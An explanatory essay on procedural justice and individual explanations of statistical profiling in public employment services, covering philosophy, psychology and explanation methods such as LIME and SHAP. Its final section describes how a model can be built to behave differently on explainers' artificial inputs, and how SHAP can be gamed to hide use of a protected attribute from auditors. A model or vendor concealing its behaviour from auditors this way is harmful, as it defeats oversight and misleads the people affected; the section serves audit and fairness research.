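# Procedural Justice as a Reason for Transparent Algorithmic Decisions in Public Administration

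## Predictions about individuals in public administration

Public agencies in many countries use statistical models to predict something about individuals, such as whether they will find work soon, and treat them differently based on the prediction. The aim is usually to direct limited staff and money to those who need them most. Unemployment offices have done this since the 1990s, and other parts of government now do it too. Much of the debate about these systems concerns their accuracy and the risk of discrimination. Another question is how much people may learn about the predictions made about them. One answer appeals to procedural justice, which is the fairness of how an agency makes a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result.

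### From record to decision

A public employment service is the state agency that registers unemployed people, helps them back to work and, in some countries, pays their benefits. Switzerland's service does not yet use statistical models for profiling, which means sorting jobseekers by a predicted outcome such as long-term unemployment. *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (Räz, 2025) builds and compares several such models using Swiss administrative records, the kind of data a Swiss profiling system would have to use.

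The clerk's file would hold 57 attributes, which are recorded facts about a person that a model uses as input. They include her age, gender, civil status, language skills, previous industry and position, previous income and the type of work she is looking for. Räz used only what the offices had already recorded, so the file would contain no questionnaire answers about her motivation and no data on the state of the economy.

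A model uses these attributes to predict the probability that she will become long-term unemployed. Räz counts people as long-term unemployed if they draw benefits in each of the first twelve months. About one jobseeker in five did so between 2014 and 2018. He fitted each model to jobseekers from one year, whose outcomes were already recorded, and tested it on jobseekers from the following year. The prediction for the clerk therefore reflects how people with attributes like hers fared in the recent past. If 40 per cent of comparable jobseekers were still on benefits after a year, a good model gives her a probability near 0.4, whatever she intends to do.

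To sort people by predicted probability, the agency needs a threshold above or below which it treats a person differently, and the model does not supply one. For illustration, Räz set a threshold that would identify 80 per cent of the people who became long-term unemployed. At that threshold, only 63 per cent of the predictions were right. Most of the errors were false alarms, because four in five jobseekers did not become long-term unemployed. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more people who needed help.

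Limited capacity can also set the threshold. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) treats the German case as the task of identifying jobseekers at risk of twelve or more months of unemployment when the capacity to help them is fixed. If a programme has a thousand places and the office fills them in order of risk, the threshold is the thousandth person's predicted risk. The clerk could then lose her place because more people registered that month, even though her own prediction had not changed.

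Someone must also decide how to use the prediction. In *From rules to forests*, a study of the employment service in Catalonia, Junquera and Kern (2025) separate the profiling step, which estimates something the office cannot yet observe, from the decision step, which uses that estimate to determine who gets what. The decision step is a matter of policy. Austria's employment service, for example, uses a tool to sort jobseekers into three streams of service, but puts people under 25 in the middle stream even when their score is low.

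Finally, the clerk meets a caseworker, the official who handles her case and makes or signs the decision. The caseworker may offer her a course or more frequent interviews. Some of these measures are compulsory, so a high prediction can bring her obligations as well as help, and a false alarm can take up time she would have spent looking for work.

### Rules, caseworkers and statistics

*Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019), a survey for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), distinguishes statistical prediction from two other ways of sorting jobseekers, by rules and by caseworkers.

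Rule-based profiling assigns people to groups by criteria that officials or politicians have written down, such as age, education or time out of work. Until October 2018, the employment service in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, aimed to serve jobseekers under 25 within four months of registration and everyone else within twelve. The rule was easy to understand but did not track risk very closely. A 55-year-old was less likely to find work than a young jobseeker with the same schooling, but had to wait longer. Other rules are more elaborate. Greece sorts people into five groups with a questionnaire of about 30 questions, according to the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*. The Catalan service adds up points for factors such as work experience and skills into an employability score between 0 and 139. Junquera and Kern report that the weights came from human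 intuition rather than a statistical method.

Caseworker-based profiling leaves the judgement to the official. In Germany, at the time of the OECD survey, caseworkers classified people as easy or hard to place after an hour-long interview at the start of their unemployment. Each caseworker in effect uses their own model, often an implicit one, so two caseworkers may judge the same person differently and be unable to say exactly why.

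In statistical profiling, developers choose the outcome and the attributes, and a statistical method computes the weight of each attribute from past cases. The most common method in the OECD survey was logistic regression, which adds up the weighted values of the attributes and converts the sum into a probability. Flanders replaced its age rule with a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. It uses hundreds of variables, including the jobseeker's clicks on the service's website. A person can see how a logistic regression works from its weights, at least when it has few attributes, but the Flemish model is a black box, too complex for anyone to read directly.

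Services often mix these approaches. In the Netherlands, according to Desiere and colleagues, a statistical prediction determined when the service invited a jobseeker to a first interview, but a fixed rule meant that everyone was invited after six months regardless of the prediction.

Statistical models predict unemployment only modestly better than random selection and misclassify many people, according to IZA World of Labor's *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers*. It is not settled whether they do better than caseworkers. Desiere and colleagues found two studies that made the comparison. In a pilot in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, the tool estimated the length of unemployment correctly in about 60 per cent of cases, more often than the caseworkers did, but the records ended at 150 days and the researchers had to estimate the longer spells. A Swedish study found that the model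 identified more of the people who went on to long-term unemployment, but it also raised so many false alarms that its overall error rate was about the same as the caseworkers'.

### Decisions and recommendations

In some procedures the machine's output is the decision. Estonia's unemployment insurance fund, for instance, automates decisions on the rate and duration of unemployment pay. Such decisions mostly apply fixed legal rules to recorded facts, and they need no prediction.

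More often, profiling produces a recommendation for an official. *Trends in PES*, a survey of European employment services by Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues (2026), describes how in Norway a computer suggests a category for each jobseeker, and a counsellor must assess and confirm the suggestion before it takes effect. Dutch counsellors may adjust the profile while talking to the client. Austrian caseworkers could move a person to a stream they thought more suitable.

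How much officials contribute in practice varies, and the formal rules are a poor guide to it. In most countries in the OECD survey, caseworkers had to use the profiling tool, while Denmark and Sweden left the choice to them. But caseworkers who must use a tool do not necessarily have to follow it. The Flemish service made its tool compulsory but described it as an aid to the caseworker's decision. In Catalonia, a 2017 evaluation found that caseworkers changed the group assigned by the tool in 20 per cent of cases. Räz, however, cites research on a Polish profiling tool under which caseworkers disengaged from a process that had become automatic in practice, although an official still took part. If an official signed off the clerk's case in this way, nobody would really have considered it.

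### How widely agencies use predictions

The United States introduced a working system of statistical profiling in 1996, and Australia followed in 1998. In 2019, Desiere and colleagues listed 11 countries with a statistical tool in use or under development, eight of them in Europe. Eight of the 11 used classical statistics such as logistic regression, and three (Belgium, Denmark and New Zealand) used machine learning, which includes random forests. Räz reports that a 2023 review counted 13 countries and that a 2024 study found machine learning in three additional ones.

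The newest figures come from Jalvingh and colleagues, who surveyed 32 European services in the spring of 2025. Eighteen of them combined digital and in-person steps when profiling jobseekers. Profiling was mostly digital in Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden, entirely digital in Estonia, and mostly or wholly in person in the remaining ten services. These figures show whether profiling was done digitally or in person, not which method was used, and an online questionnaire with fixed rules is as digital as a statistical model. The count of 13 countries therefore remains the better guide to statistical profiling.

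Nineteen of the 32 employment services used artificial intelligence somewhere in their work, but not necessarily for profiling. The OECD's *A new dawn for public employment services* reports that employment services in OECD countries most commonly use AI to match people with vacancies.

Public employment services seem to be moving towards algorithmic profiling of jobseekers, although it is less clear exactly how many already use it. Finland, where profiling is still done entirely in person, is developing an AI-based service to assess what support jobseekers need and expects to introduce it in 2027. Switzerland's strategy for 2030 also includes a tool for analysing jobseekers' prospects, though Räz notes that its form is still unclear.

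Besides employment offices, tax and benefit agencies use predictions to choose which claims to check for fraud, and some child protection services use them to help decide which reports about families to investigate. Courts in the United States have consulted COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. The steps from record to decision are much the same in these fields, but a false alarm does more harm. In an employment office it may send a jobseeker to a course she did not need, whereas in child protection it may lead to a family being investigated.

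### What an agency can be transparent about

Calls for transparency in this area conflate several demands that an agency could meet separately. The most basic is to disclose that a system exists, for instance in a public register that names the tool and its purpose. Citizens who know that a profiling tool exists can at least ask about it.

A more demanding request is that the agency publish how the model works in general: the attributes it uses, the weight of each and how often its predictions are wrong. Researchers can then test the model, and elected representatives can debate it. Such a publication could include a curve like one from a model in Räz's study, which relates a jobseeker's previous insured income to the risk of long-term unemployment. The risk rises with income up to about 4,000 francs, falls between roughly 4,000 and 6,000, and rises again above that. People who saw the curve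 could question whether this pattern made sense. Disclosing that a tool exists does not give them this information. The OECD survey described Austria's tool and named its statistical method, yet Räz still cites it as an example of a tool that lacks transparency, because the public had no access to the tool.

The remaining demand is for an individual explanation, which states how a person's attributes produced their prediction. The clerk's explanation might show how much her age raised her prediction and how much her long work record lowered it. A published formula would not give her this unless she also knew what the office had on file about her and could do the calculation herself. Conversely, an office could fully explain her prediction to her without disclosing the model to anyone else.

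*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction in different terms. It uses "transparency" for decision logic that is open to public scrutiny, and connects it with democratic participation. It uses "explainability" for reasons that an agency can communicate to the people affected so that they can contest a decision, and places it under procedural justice.

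The individual explanation is the one that matters for the argument from procedural justice. Räz claims that interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to read their workings directly, provide "a kind of procedural justice" by showing jobseekers how their attributes lead to their predictions. If Räz is right, the explanation gives the clerk this kind of justice even when it changes neither her prediction nor the support she receives, because procedural justice concerns how a decision is made.

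## What procedural justice means

Procedural justice applies to procedures rather than results. A procedure here is a rule for allocating benefits, burdens or harms. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) describes a procedure more precisely as a sequence of actions that produces a given outcome for a person who meets some criterion. The criterion may combine many considerations of different weights, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself. Criminal trials and hiring are procedures in this sense, and so is offering a course to every jobseeker whose predicted risk is above a threshold.

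### Procedure and result

Distributive justice concerns who ends up with what. It requires whoever is sharing out a resource to follow some relevant criterion, such as equality, desert or need. *Justice*, David Miller's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses Aristotle's example that if there are fewer flutes than people who want to play them, the best players should have them. In an employment office, the distributive question is whether places on a course should go to the people most at risk of long-term unemployment, those who would gain most from the course or those who have waited longest. The procedural question is how the office finds out who these people are and how it treats them in the process.

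Many writers call the justice of results "substantive" justice. Ehrenberg (2003), in *Procedural Justice and Information in Conflict-Resolving Institutions*, prefers "outcome justice" because rules of procedure can have substance too. The presumption of innocence, for example, is a weighty moral commitment about how a court conducts a trial. Ehrenberg also describes a library that cannot afford every book its readers need. Its process for choosing books may be just or unjust, and either kind of process may lead to a choice that is fair or unfair to all its readers. The same is true in the clerk's case. A caseworker who disliked her could by luck send her on exactly the course she needs, and a careful and courteous one could send her on a course that is useless to her.

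### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice

Most later discussions start from distinctions the philosopher John Rawls drew in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971). He distinguished procedures by whether there is a standard for the right result that does not depend on the procedure, and whether the procedure is sure to produce a result that meets that standard.

In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for a fair outcome and a procedure guaranteed to produce that outcome. Rawls's example is a group of people dividing a cake, on the assumption that equal shares are fair. If the person who cuts the cake takes the last slice, that person will cut equal slices to get as large a slice as possible, as long as they can cut evenly and want the cake. Rawls thought such cases were rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

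A criminal trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice. A court should convict the defendant if and only if she committed the offence, so there is an independent standard for a correct verdict, but no rules of evidence can ensure that the court always meets it. A court that follows every rule may still convict an innocent person, which Rawls counts as an injustice even though nobody is at fault.

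Pure procedural justice applies where there is no independent standard for a fair outcome. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is. Miller's encyclopedia entry uses the example of a coin toss to decide which team starts a game, since neither team has a claim to start. Rawls adds that people must actually carry out the procedure. Someone who pockets the money on the table cannot defend the result by pointing out that fair bets could have produced it.

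A risk prediction resembles a trial in that the standard for a correct outcome is independent of the procedure, and the procedure does not reliably meet it. The standard in Räz's study was a full year on benefits. German law uses a similar one, more than a year out of work, which about 15 per cent of the cases in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) met. Both standards are independent because an official can apply them to a person's record without knowing anything about the model. The many false alarms in Räz's study show that the procedure is unreliable. *Fair Equality of Chances*, a work by Loi, Herlitz and Heidari on decisions based on statistical predictions, describes imperfect procedures as just because they achieve just outcomes imperfectly but fairly.

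The comparison with a trial has limits, because a court tries to establish something that has already happened, whereas the office tries to predict something that its own actions may change. If the clerk takes a course and finds work in the eighth month, the prediction will look like a false alarm, even if she would have been unemployed for two years without the course. The office therefore has an independent standard but cannot always tell whether it has met it. Even correct predictions do not settle who should get a place. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* notes that countries use different cut-offs for long-term unemployment, and someone who will be out of work for eleven months may need help more than someone who will be out of work for thirteen.

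Pure procedural justice could still have a small role in such an office. If two jobseekers had the same predicted risk and equally good claims to the last place, a lottery between them would be fair whoever won.

Rawls's scheme leaves open whether the justice of an imperfect procedure depends only on its results. *Procedural justice* (2014), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, explains that in the pure case a just procedure makes its results just, while in the other cases just results make the procedure just. If nothing else made an imperfect procedure just, an office would have no reason of procedural justice to show the clerk how it arrived at her prediction, unless doing so led to better decisions. Räz's argument works only if a procedure can treat people justly or unjustly apart from its results.

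### Treating people justly whatever the result

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller defends the possibility that a procedure can be just or unjust apart from its results. According to Miller, most philosophers think the justice of a procedure, such as a trial, depends largely on the results it tends to produce. But a procedure can also treat the people who go through it unjustly, for example by denying them adequate opportunities to put forward their claims or by making them reveal personal information that they find humiliating. Two procedures with the same results may differ in these respects, so it could be wrong to replace one with the other.

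Suppose one office asks jobseekers about their debts and mental health at a counter where others can hear, while another makes equally good predictions from records it already holds. Both send the same people to the same courses. If the first office still wrongs its jobseekers, the justice of a procedure cannot depend only on its results. Someone who cares only about results could count the jobseekers' distress as a result. That accounts for cases in which people mind how an office treats them, but it is harder to explain on this view what is wrong when a caseworker ignores everything a jobseeker says, she never finds out, and listening would not have changed the decision.

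In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), Miller explains the additional value of a fair procedure as respect for the people subject to it. On this view, a fair procedure must be accurate in the sense that it tries to uncover all the information relevant to an allocation, even where a less thorough method works well overall. A statistical model can fail to do this. If the clerk had a firm job offer for the following month that did not appear in her file, Räz's models would give her the same prediction as someone with an identical file and no offer. An office that followed Miller's requirement would ask her for any missing information before acting on the prediction.

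Seeking out all relevant information can conflict with sparing people humiliating questions. A jobseeker's health may be a good predictor of how long she will be unemployed, but she may have good reason to keep it private. Ehrenberg argues that procedural justice sometimes requires an institution to leave out relevant information, because too much information, or the wrong kind, can make the process unjust. So collecting more data does not necessarily make an office's procedure fairer.

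In *Procedural Justice*, the legal theorist Lawrence Solum argues that a fair procedure must, where feasible, give people notice and an opportunity to be heard, and that it should otherwise aim at legally correct outcomes, with four provisos. The right to participate belongs to those whom the decision will bind. An order to attend a course binds the clerk but an offer of a voluntary one does not, so Solum's principle applies more strongly to the compulsory measures that may follow a high prediction.

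### What people judge to be fair

Psychologists also study "procedural justice", but they usually mean how fair people perceive a procedure to be, which may differ from how fair it is. Their findings are about what people value and cannot by themselves show that Miller is right.

Research on procedural justice began in the 1970s with John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who asked participants in a mock dispute what made the proceedings feel fair. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* reports that participants mentioned control over the process (influence on what the decision-maker hears) as well as control over the outcome (influence on the decision). They wanted people to be able to tell their side of the story, in person or through an advocate. Researchers now call this "voice", and the paper adds that the decision-maker must take what people say seriously and use it.

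Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others found that the chance to speak is sometimes enough to make a procedure seem fair, even when nothing people say can affect the decision. An employment office could therefore make its procedure seem fairer by listening politely to jobseekers and then doing whatever its model recommends, but few people would think this actually made the procedure fairer.

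Gerald Leventhal, another psychologist, proposed six criteria by which people judge procedures. *The Effects of Organizational Justice on Positive Organizational Behavior* lists them: a procedure should suppress bias, be consistent, rely on accurate information, be correctable, represent the concerns of everyone affected and conform to prevailing moral and ethical standards. Researchers often call the last two representation and ethicality.

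Later studies tested whether people's judgements follow such criteria. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, surveyed 341 chief executives of small Australian organisations about the officials who regulated them. Ratings of consistency, correctability, control, impartiality and ethicality were correlated closely enough to form a single measure. Ratings of accuracy were not, which suggests that the executives did not judge a procedure by how often it reached the right decision. The study found mixed support for the idea that executives who think a procedure is just comply better with the rules. Of the five correlated aspects, only control was significantly associated with changes in compliance.

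Evidence from dealings with the police and courts is more favourable. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* reports interviews with 652 people who had recently dealt with one or the other. Their view of how fair the procedure was had a major influence on their satisfaction with the outcome and their evaluation of the authorities. Seven things independently affected their judgements of fairness: whether the officials tried to be fair, behaved ethically, were honest, gave people a chance to state their case, made good decisions, allowed errors to be corrected and avoided bias. What counted as fair varied with the situation but not with the characteristics of the person. People may therefore judge an employment office and a court by different standards.

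Tyler connects these findings with legitimacy, the belief that an authority has the right to decide and that people ought to accept its decisions. Fair treatment can sustain this belief even among people who lose. One explanation, which Tyler developed with several colleagues, is that people see how officials treat them as a sign of whether they are respected members of the community. This would account for the importance of courtesy and honesty, which have little to do with whether a decision is correct. It also fits research in which some crime victims' satisfaction depended more on how they felt the police had treated them than on whether there was a prosecution.

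### What an individual explanation could contribute

Leventhal's criteria provide a test for an individual explanation of the clerk's prediction.

An explanation would most directly improve correctability. If the office has wrongly recorded the clerk's last job as temporary, an explanation that mentions temporary work lets her spot the mistake and ask for a correction, provided that someone has the power to make it. This would also help the office meet the accuracy criterion, which concerns the information behind a decision. The office could still make a wrong prediction from accurate information, and the explanation would not prevent that.

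An explanation would do less against bias. The clerk could see whether the model had used her gender or nationality, and how much difference it had made. Even a model that does not use gender may put women at a disadvantage through attributes more common among them, such as part-time work. Her explanation might show that part-time work had raised her risk, but she would need data on many other people to know whether this amounted to bias against women.

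An explanation could reveal an objectionable practice, but it would not improve the practice's ethicality. For example, a Flemish jobseeker who learned that her clicks on the employment service's website had raised her predicted risk would have grounds to object that the service should not have used them.

Consistency depends on how an office treats different people, so a single explanation is little evidence of it. A fixed model gives the same prediction to people with the same attributes, whether or not anyone explains it, but the caseworkers who act on the prediction may be less consistent.

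Representation requires the jobseeker to give information to the office, whereas an explanation gives information to the jobseeker. An explanation might help her decide what to raise with her caseworker, but it would not give her any more of a say if the caseworker has no time or authority to depart from the prediction.

An explanation would therefore help meet Leventhal's criteria mainly if the clerk or someone else used it. None of the six requires an office to help people understand how it reached a decision. Psychologists later called this requirement informational justice. In the early 1990s Jerald Greenberg, who studied fairness in workplaces, distinguished two aspects of how people are treated during a procedure. Interpersonal justice is about politeness, dignity and respect, while informational justice is about explanations of why the decision-maker followed a procedure in a certain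 way or distributed outcomes as they did. People perceive more informational justice when they find the explanation more adequate.

An individual explanation of a prediction fits best under informational justice, but it covers only part of what Greenberg meant by the term. The clerk does not learn from it why the office tries to predict long-term unemployment, why it set the threshold where it did, or why people above the threshold have to attend a course. The office could explain these choices through a caseworker or a leaflet even if the model were a black box.

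Informational justice, as psychologists measure it, is also a kind of perceived fairness, so a false explanation that satisfied people could score as well as a true one. Räz's claim is about procedural justice itself, so evidence about whether jobseekers like explanations would not be enough to prove or refute it.

### Procedural fairness in machine learning

In machine learning, "procedural fairness" usually refers to a property of the model. Some researchers use the term for which attributes a model may use, for instance whether an office may predict unemployment from nationality. This is similar to Ehrenberg's concern with information that an institution should leave out. Others use it for whether a model uses its attributes in the same way for different groups.

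Popoola and Sheppard (2026) adopt the latter meaning in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications. They require that the criteria a model uses to evaluate people not vary systematically between protected groups, such as those defined by race or gender. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in the group they belong to. The model approves both, so comparing the results reveals no problem. But it counts debt more heavily against one applicant and income more heavily in favour of the other. Popoola and Sheppard call this procedural bias.

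The same could happen in an employment office. Suppose a career break raised a woman's predicted risk by ten percentage points and a man's by four, while long service with one employer lowered hers by ten and his by four. If their files were otherwise identical, a woman and a man with both attributes could receive the same prediction, but if both had only the career break, the woman's predicted risk would be higher. An ordinary logistic regression would not produce this pattern, because it adds the same amount to everyone's score for a given attribute unless its developers include terms that combine gender with other attributes. A random forest can produce it without anyone intending it, since its decision trees may separate women from men and then use career breaks differently for each group.

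Popoola and Sheppard trace their notion of procedural fairness to Thibaut and Walker and to Rawls, but it is closer to Leventhal's criterion of consistency, applied to groups. It has little to do with voice or with how officials treat people. A model could pass an office's test for procedural fairness in this sense without any jobseeker knowing that the model existed. An office could also give every jobseeker an accurate explanation of a model that treated women and men differently, and nobody would notice the difference until someone compared the explanations.

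## How to show what each attribute did to a prediction

An individual explanation usually lists contributions, the amounts by which each attribute raised or lowered a person's prediction. It can help a jobseeker find a mistake in her file only if it is faithful, meaning it accurately describes what the model did. Some models are simple enough that an official can read the contributions directly from them. Other models require a second method to estimate the contributions, and the estimates may be wrong.

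### Logistic regression

Logistic regression converts each person's total score into a probability with the formula

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

where e is a constant of about 2.718. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent. As the score falls or rises, the probability approaches 0 or 100 per cent without ever reaching it.

Suppose the clerk's office uses a small model with four yes-or-no attributes. The figures here are invented. A person with none of the attributes has the base score of −1.4, which corresponds to a 20 per cent risk of long-term unemployment. The clerk has all four.

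| Attribute | Contribution | Score so far | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | | −1.4 | 20% |
| Over 55 | +0.6 | −0.8 | 31% |
| No job recorded in the past year | +0.3 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Previous monthly wage above 6,000 francs | +0.2 | −0.3 | 43% |
| Good command of the local language | −0.1 | −0.4 | 40% |

The office's threshold is 35 per cent, so the clerk has to attend a course.

Suppose she had a job until four months ago and the office failed to record it. Without the 0.3 for the missing job, her score is −0.7 and her risk is 33 per cent, which is below the threshold. She could find the mistake from the table, and anyone with a calculator could check the correction. The table also shows which mistakes would not have changed the decision. If the office had got her wage wrong instead, her corrected score would be −0.6, a risk of just over 35 per cent, and she would still have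 to attend.

The contributions add up exactly only when they are expressed as scores. The missing job raises the clerk's risk from 33 to 40 per cent, but it would raise the risk of someone with the base score only from 20 to 25 per cent. An office might prefer to tell people how many percentage points each attribute changed their risk by, because few jobseekers know what a score of 0.3 means. If it calculated this for the clerk by removing one attribute at a time, the four effects would add up to about 22 points, although her risk is only about 20 points above the base.

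The contributions also depend on the person the clerk is compared with. If the developers had started from someone who speaks the local language well, the base score would have been −1.5 and the clerk's language skills would not have appeared in the table. Her risk would still have been 40 per cent. Both explanations would be faithful, so an explanation has to include its starting point.

Real models are much larger. Räz converted the 57 attributes in the Swiss records into 120 terms, because an attribute with several categories, such as civil status, needs several yes-or-no terms. He then used the lasso, which pushes the weights of less useful terms to zero. A mild setting left 115 terms and a stricter one left 79, with a small loss of predictive performance. A list of 79 contributions is faithful to the model, but hardly any jobseeker would read it, so an office would have to show only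 the largest and say that it had left out the rest.

### Decision trees and explainable boosting machines

A decision tree sorts people with a series of questions. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* (Berman, 2024) describes a tree with five attributes that the Danish employment service has used. Jobseekers who are not confident of finding work have a predicted risk of 83 per cent, whatever their other attributes. For the rest, the tree uses age, previous employment and migration status to assign one of three other figures. To explain a prediction, the service only has to describe the person's path through the tree. In Berman's example, a person has a predicted risk of 64 per cent because they expect to find work within six months, are an immigrant from a non-Western country and are over 56. The whole tree could be drawn as a flowchart, so jobseekers could also see which answers would have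 led to a different figure.

This works only for small trees. The random forest in Räz's study combined 500 trees, each of which applied up to ten tests in a row.

Secrecy can also turn a simple model into a black box. Berman describes a Polish system that added up points for the answers to 24 questions. Anyone could have done the sum by hand, but the service did not disclose how many points each answer was worth.

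An explainable boosting machine is more flexible than logistic regression but still adds up contributions. A logistic regression that uses age in years adds the same amount for each extra year, although the difference between 57 and 58 may matter much more than the difference between 37 and 38. The boosting machine replaces this fixed amount with a curve, which can rise, fall or stay level at different ages. It has one curve for each attribute and also includes some pairs of attributes:

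score = base + f(age) + f(wage) + … + f(age, wage) + …

To fit the model, the software makes small corrections to the scores, each based on a single attribute. Over many rounds, these corrections add up to a curve for each attribute. The software treats pairs of attributes in the same way, so the model can account for combinations. For instance, being over 55 might add more to a construction worker's risk than to an accountant's. An explanation has to report the contribution of a pair for both attributes together.

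An official can explain the prediction for the clerk by looking up the value of each curve at her age, wage and so on. These values add up exactly to her score, as in the table. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls such explanations "lossless".

The boosting machine cannot represent interactions among three or more attributes. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that models which add up curves perform worse where such interactions dominate, although they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data. Administrative records are tabular.

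### Explaining a black box after the fact

An office that uses a random forest or a neural network cannot read each attribute's contribution directly from the model, but it can change a person's file, run the altered file through the model and see what happens to the prediction. The common methods of after-the-fact explanation do this systematically.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the black box with a simple model that behaves similarly for people like the clerk. It works as follows:

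1. The software makes several thousand copies of the clerk's file and changes the values in them at random. One copy might make her 49, and another might halve her wage.
2. It runs every copy through the black box and records the predictions.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like her real file.
4. It fits a linear model, usually with only a few attributes, to the weighted predictions.
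5. It reports the weights in the linear model as the contributions of her attributes.

The Swedish employment service used LIME to rank most of the attributes named in its letters to jobseekers. In an example from Berman, a neural network predicts that a person has a 20 per cent chance of finding work within six months, and LIME estimates that age contributed +0.4 per cent and education −0.3 per cent.

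SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint gain among the players who contributed to it. Suppose a random forest uses only two attributes. It predicts a 20 per cent risk for the average jobseeker, 30 per cent given only the clerk's age, 24 per cent given only that she has no recent job, and 40 per cent given both. Adding age first attributes 10 points to age and 10 to the missing job. Adding the missing job first attributes 4 points to the job and 16 to age. SHAP averages over the two orders, which gives 13 points for age and 7 for the missing job. These add up to the 20-point difference between the clerk and the average jobseeker.

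The software cannot leave an attribute out, because the forest requires a value for it. KernelSHAP, the version that works with any model, replaces the attribute's value with values from a sample of other people's files. With 57 attributes there are more than a hundred thousand trillion combinations, so KernelSHAP tests only some and estimates the contributions from those. TreeSHAP, a version for tree models, avoids most of this work by using the structure of the trees.

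A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, without giving each attribute's contribution. The software searches for a small change to the person's file that would move the prediction across the threshold. The developers specify beforehand which attributes may change and how large a change counts as small. In the clerk's case, one counterfactual explanation is that she would not have had to attend the course if the office had recorded a job in the past year. Another is that she would not have had to attend if she were under 55, which would have put her risk at 27 per cent.

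An office can check a counterfactual explanation by running the altered file through the model, even if nobody understands how the model works. The explanation is therefore faithful about the one change it mentions, but it leaves out how much everything else counted. Making that change would not necessarily improve a person's prospects either. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes this point about science, where knowing what an accurate model relies on does not tell a scientist whether the world works in the same way. For example, a model may give people with a driving licence a lower risk because they tend to live in places with more jobs, in which case passing the test would not help someone who lives elsewhere.

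### Why after-the-fact explanations can mislead

In a widely cited 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that agencies should not use black-box models for high-stakes decisions and then explain them. An explanation cannot match the black box completely, because it would then be a simple model that the agency could use instead. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether hers is one of them. Rudin also thought that agencies rarely need black boxes, because interpretable models are often just as accurate. Räz accepts her argument about explanations but not all of her claim about accuracy.

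*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) supports Rudin's argument, objecting that post-hoc explanations approximate a system's outputs and have no formal connection to the model that produced them. This objection applies to LIME, which fits a separate model, but less to TreeSHAP, which calculates its results from the trees themselves. Even exact Shapley values don't show how one attribute's effect depends on another. In the example with two attributes, a reader can't tell from the figures of 13 and 7 points that the missing job mattered more than twice as much for someone of the clerk's age as for the average jobseeker.

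The altered files can also cause errors. A method that changes attributes independently of one another can produce a file for a 22-year-old with thirty years of insurance contributions. The model has never made predictions for such a person, so its prediction means little, but the method still uses it to explain the prediction for a real one.

#### Disagreement between explanations

Different methods can give different explanations of the same prediction. *XALIGN* (2026) compared TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME and found that they sometimes differed on how much an attribute mattered, and even on whether it raised or lowered the prediction. Differences were more likely where attributes interacted or the data were sparse. *GRANITE* (2026) traces such differences mainly to how methods divide up the effect of an interaction and how they treat attributes that go together, such as age and years of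 contributions.

A single method can also give different explanations of the same prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports two runs of the same SHAP software on one credit application that a model had confidently refused. The second run emphasised the applicant's savings, current account and credit history, while the first emphasised other factors. The model and the application were unchanged, but the runs differed because the method relies on random samples. LIME has the same weakness. If an office used such a method, the clerk's explanation might depend on the day the office printed her letter.

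The results are sometimes more consistent. Researchers who worked with the Flemish service's random forest compared SHAP with a faster approximation designed for trees and found that the two explained the model in very similar ways. This is reassuring for an office that has to produce thousands of explanations a day. However, the methods are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence of faithfulness than agreement between unrelated methods would be. *XALIGN* suggests treating disagreement between methods as a sign that an analyst should look more closely before acting on a prediction.

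Interpretable models do not remove all disagreement between explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same predictions and found that their SHAP explanations could differ, depending on the type of model. Equally accurate models can use the attributes differently. If the clerk's office had chosen a boosting machine instead of a logistic regression, she might have received the same prediction with different contributions, and both explanations would have been faithful.

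Models can also disagree about the predictions themselves. Junquera and Kern compared their models with a measure that is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree about everyone. With a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error, agreement between their random forest and logistic regression was 0.58. Agreement between the random forest and a gradient boosting model was only 0.67, even though both are made of trees. A faithful explanation shows the clerk why this office's model gave her this prediction, but not why she is at risk or whether another good model would have put her below the threshold.

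#### Manipulation

Someone with a reason to hide how a model works can exploit these weaknesses. LIME and KernelSHAP test a model on artificial files, many of which do not look like those of real people. A developer can therefore build a model that discriminates when a file looks real but relies on an irrelevant attribute when it looks artificial. The method then reports that the irrelevant attribute mattered most. Popoola and Sheppard describe experiments on predictions of income and reoffending in which both methods gave misleading explanations of such models, which lost very little accuracy. They also report a proof that a misleading explanation can go undetected even when the auditor sees every prediction, if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations and never inspects the model.

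Some ways of manipulating an explanation take less effort. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) showed that SHAP can rate an attribute as less important if the developer merely groups its values differently before training. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a vendor that sells a model using a protected attribute, such as race, and chooses the groups so that an auditor will not notice. Public agencies often buy software, so a vendor could deceive them in this way.

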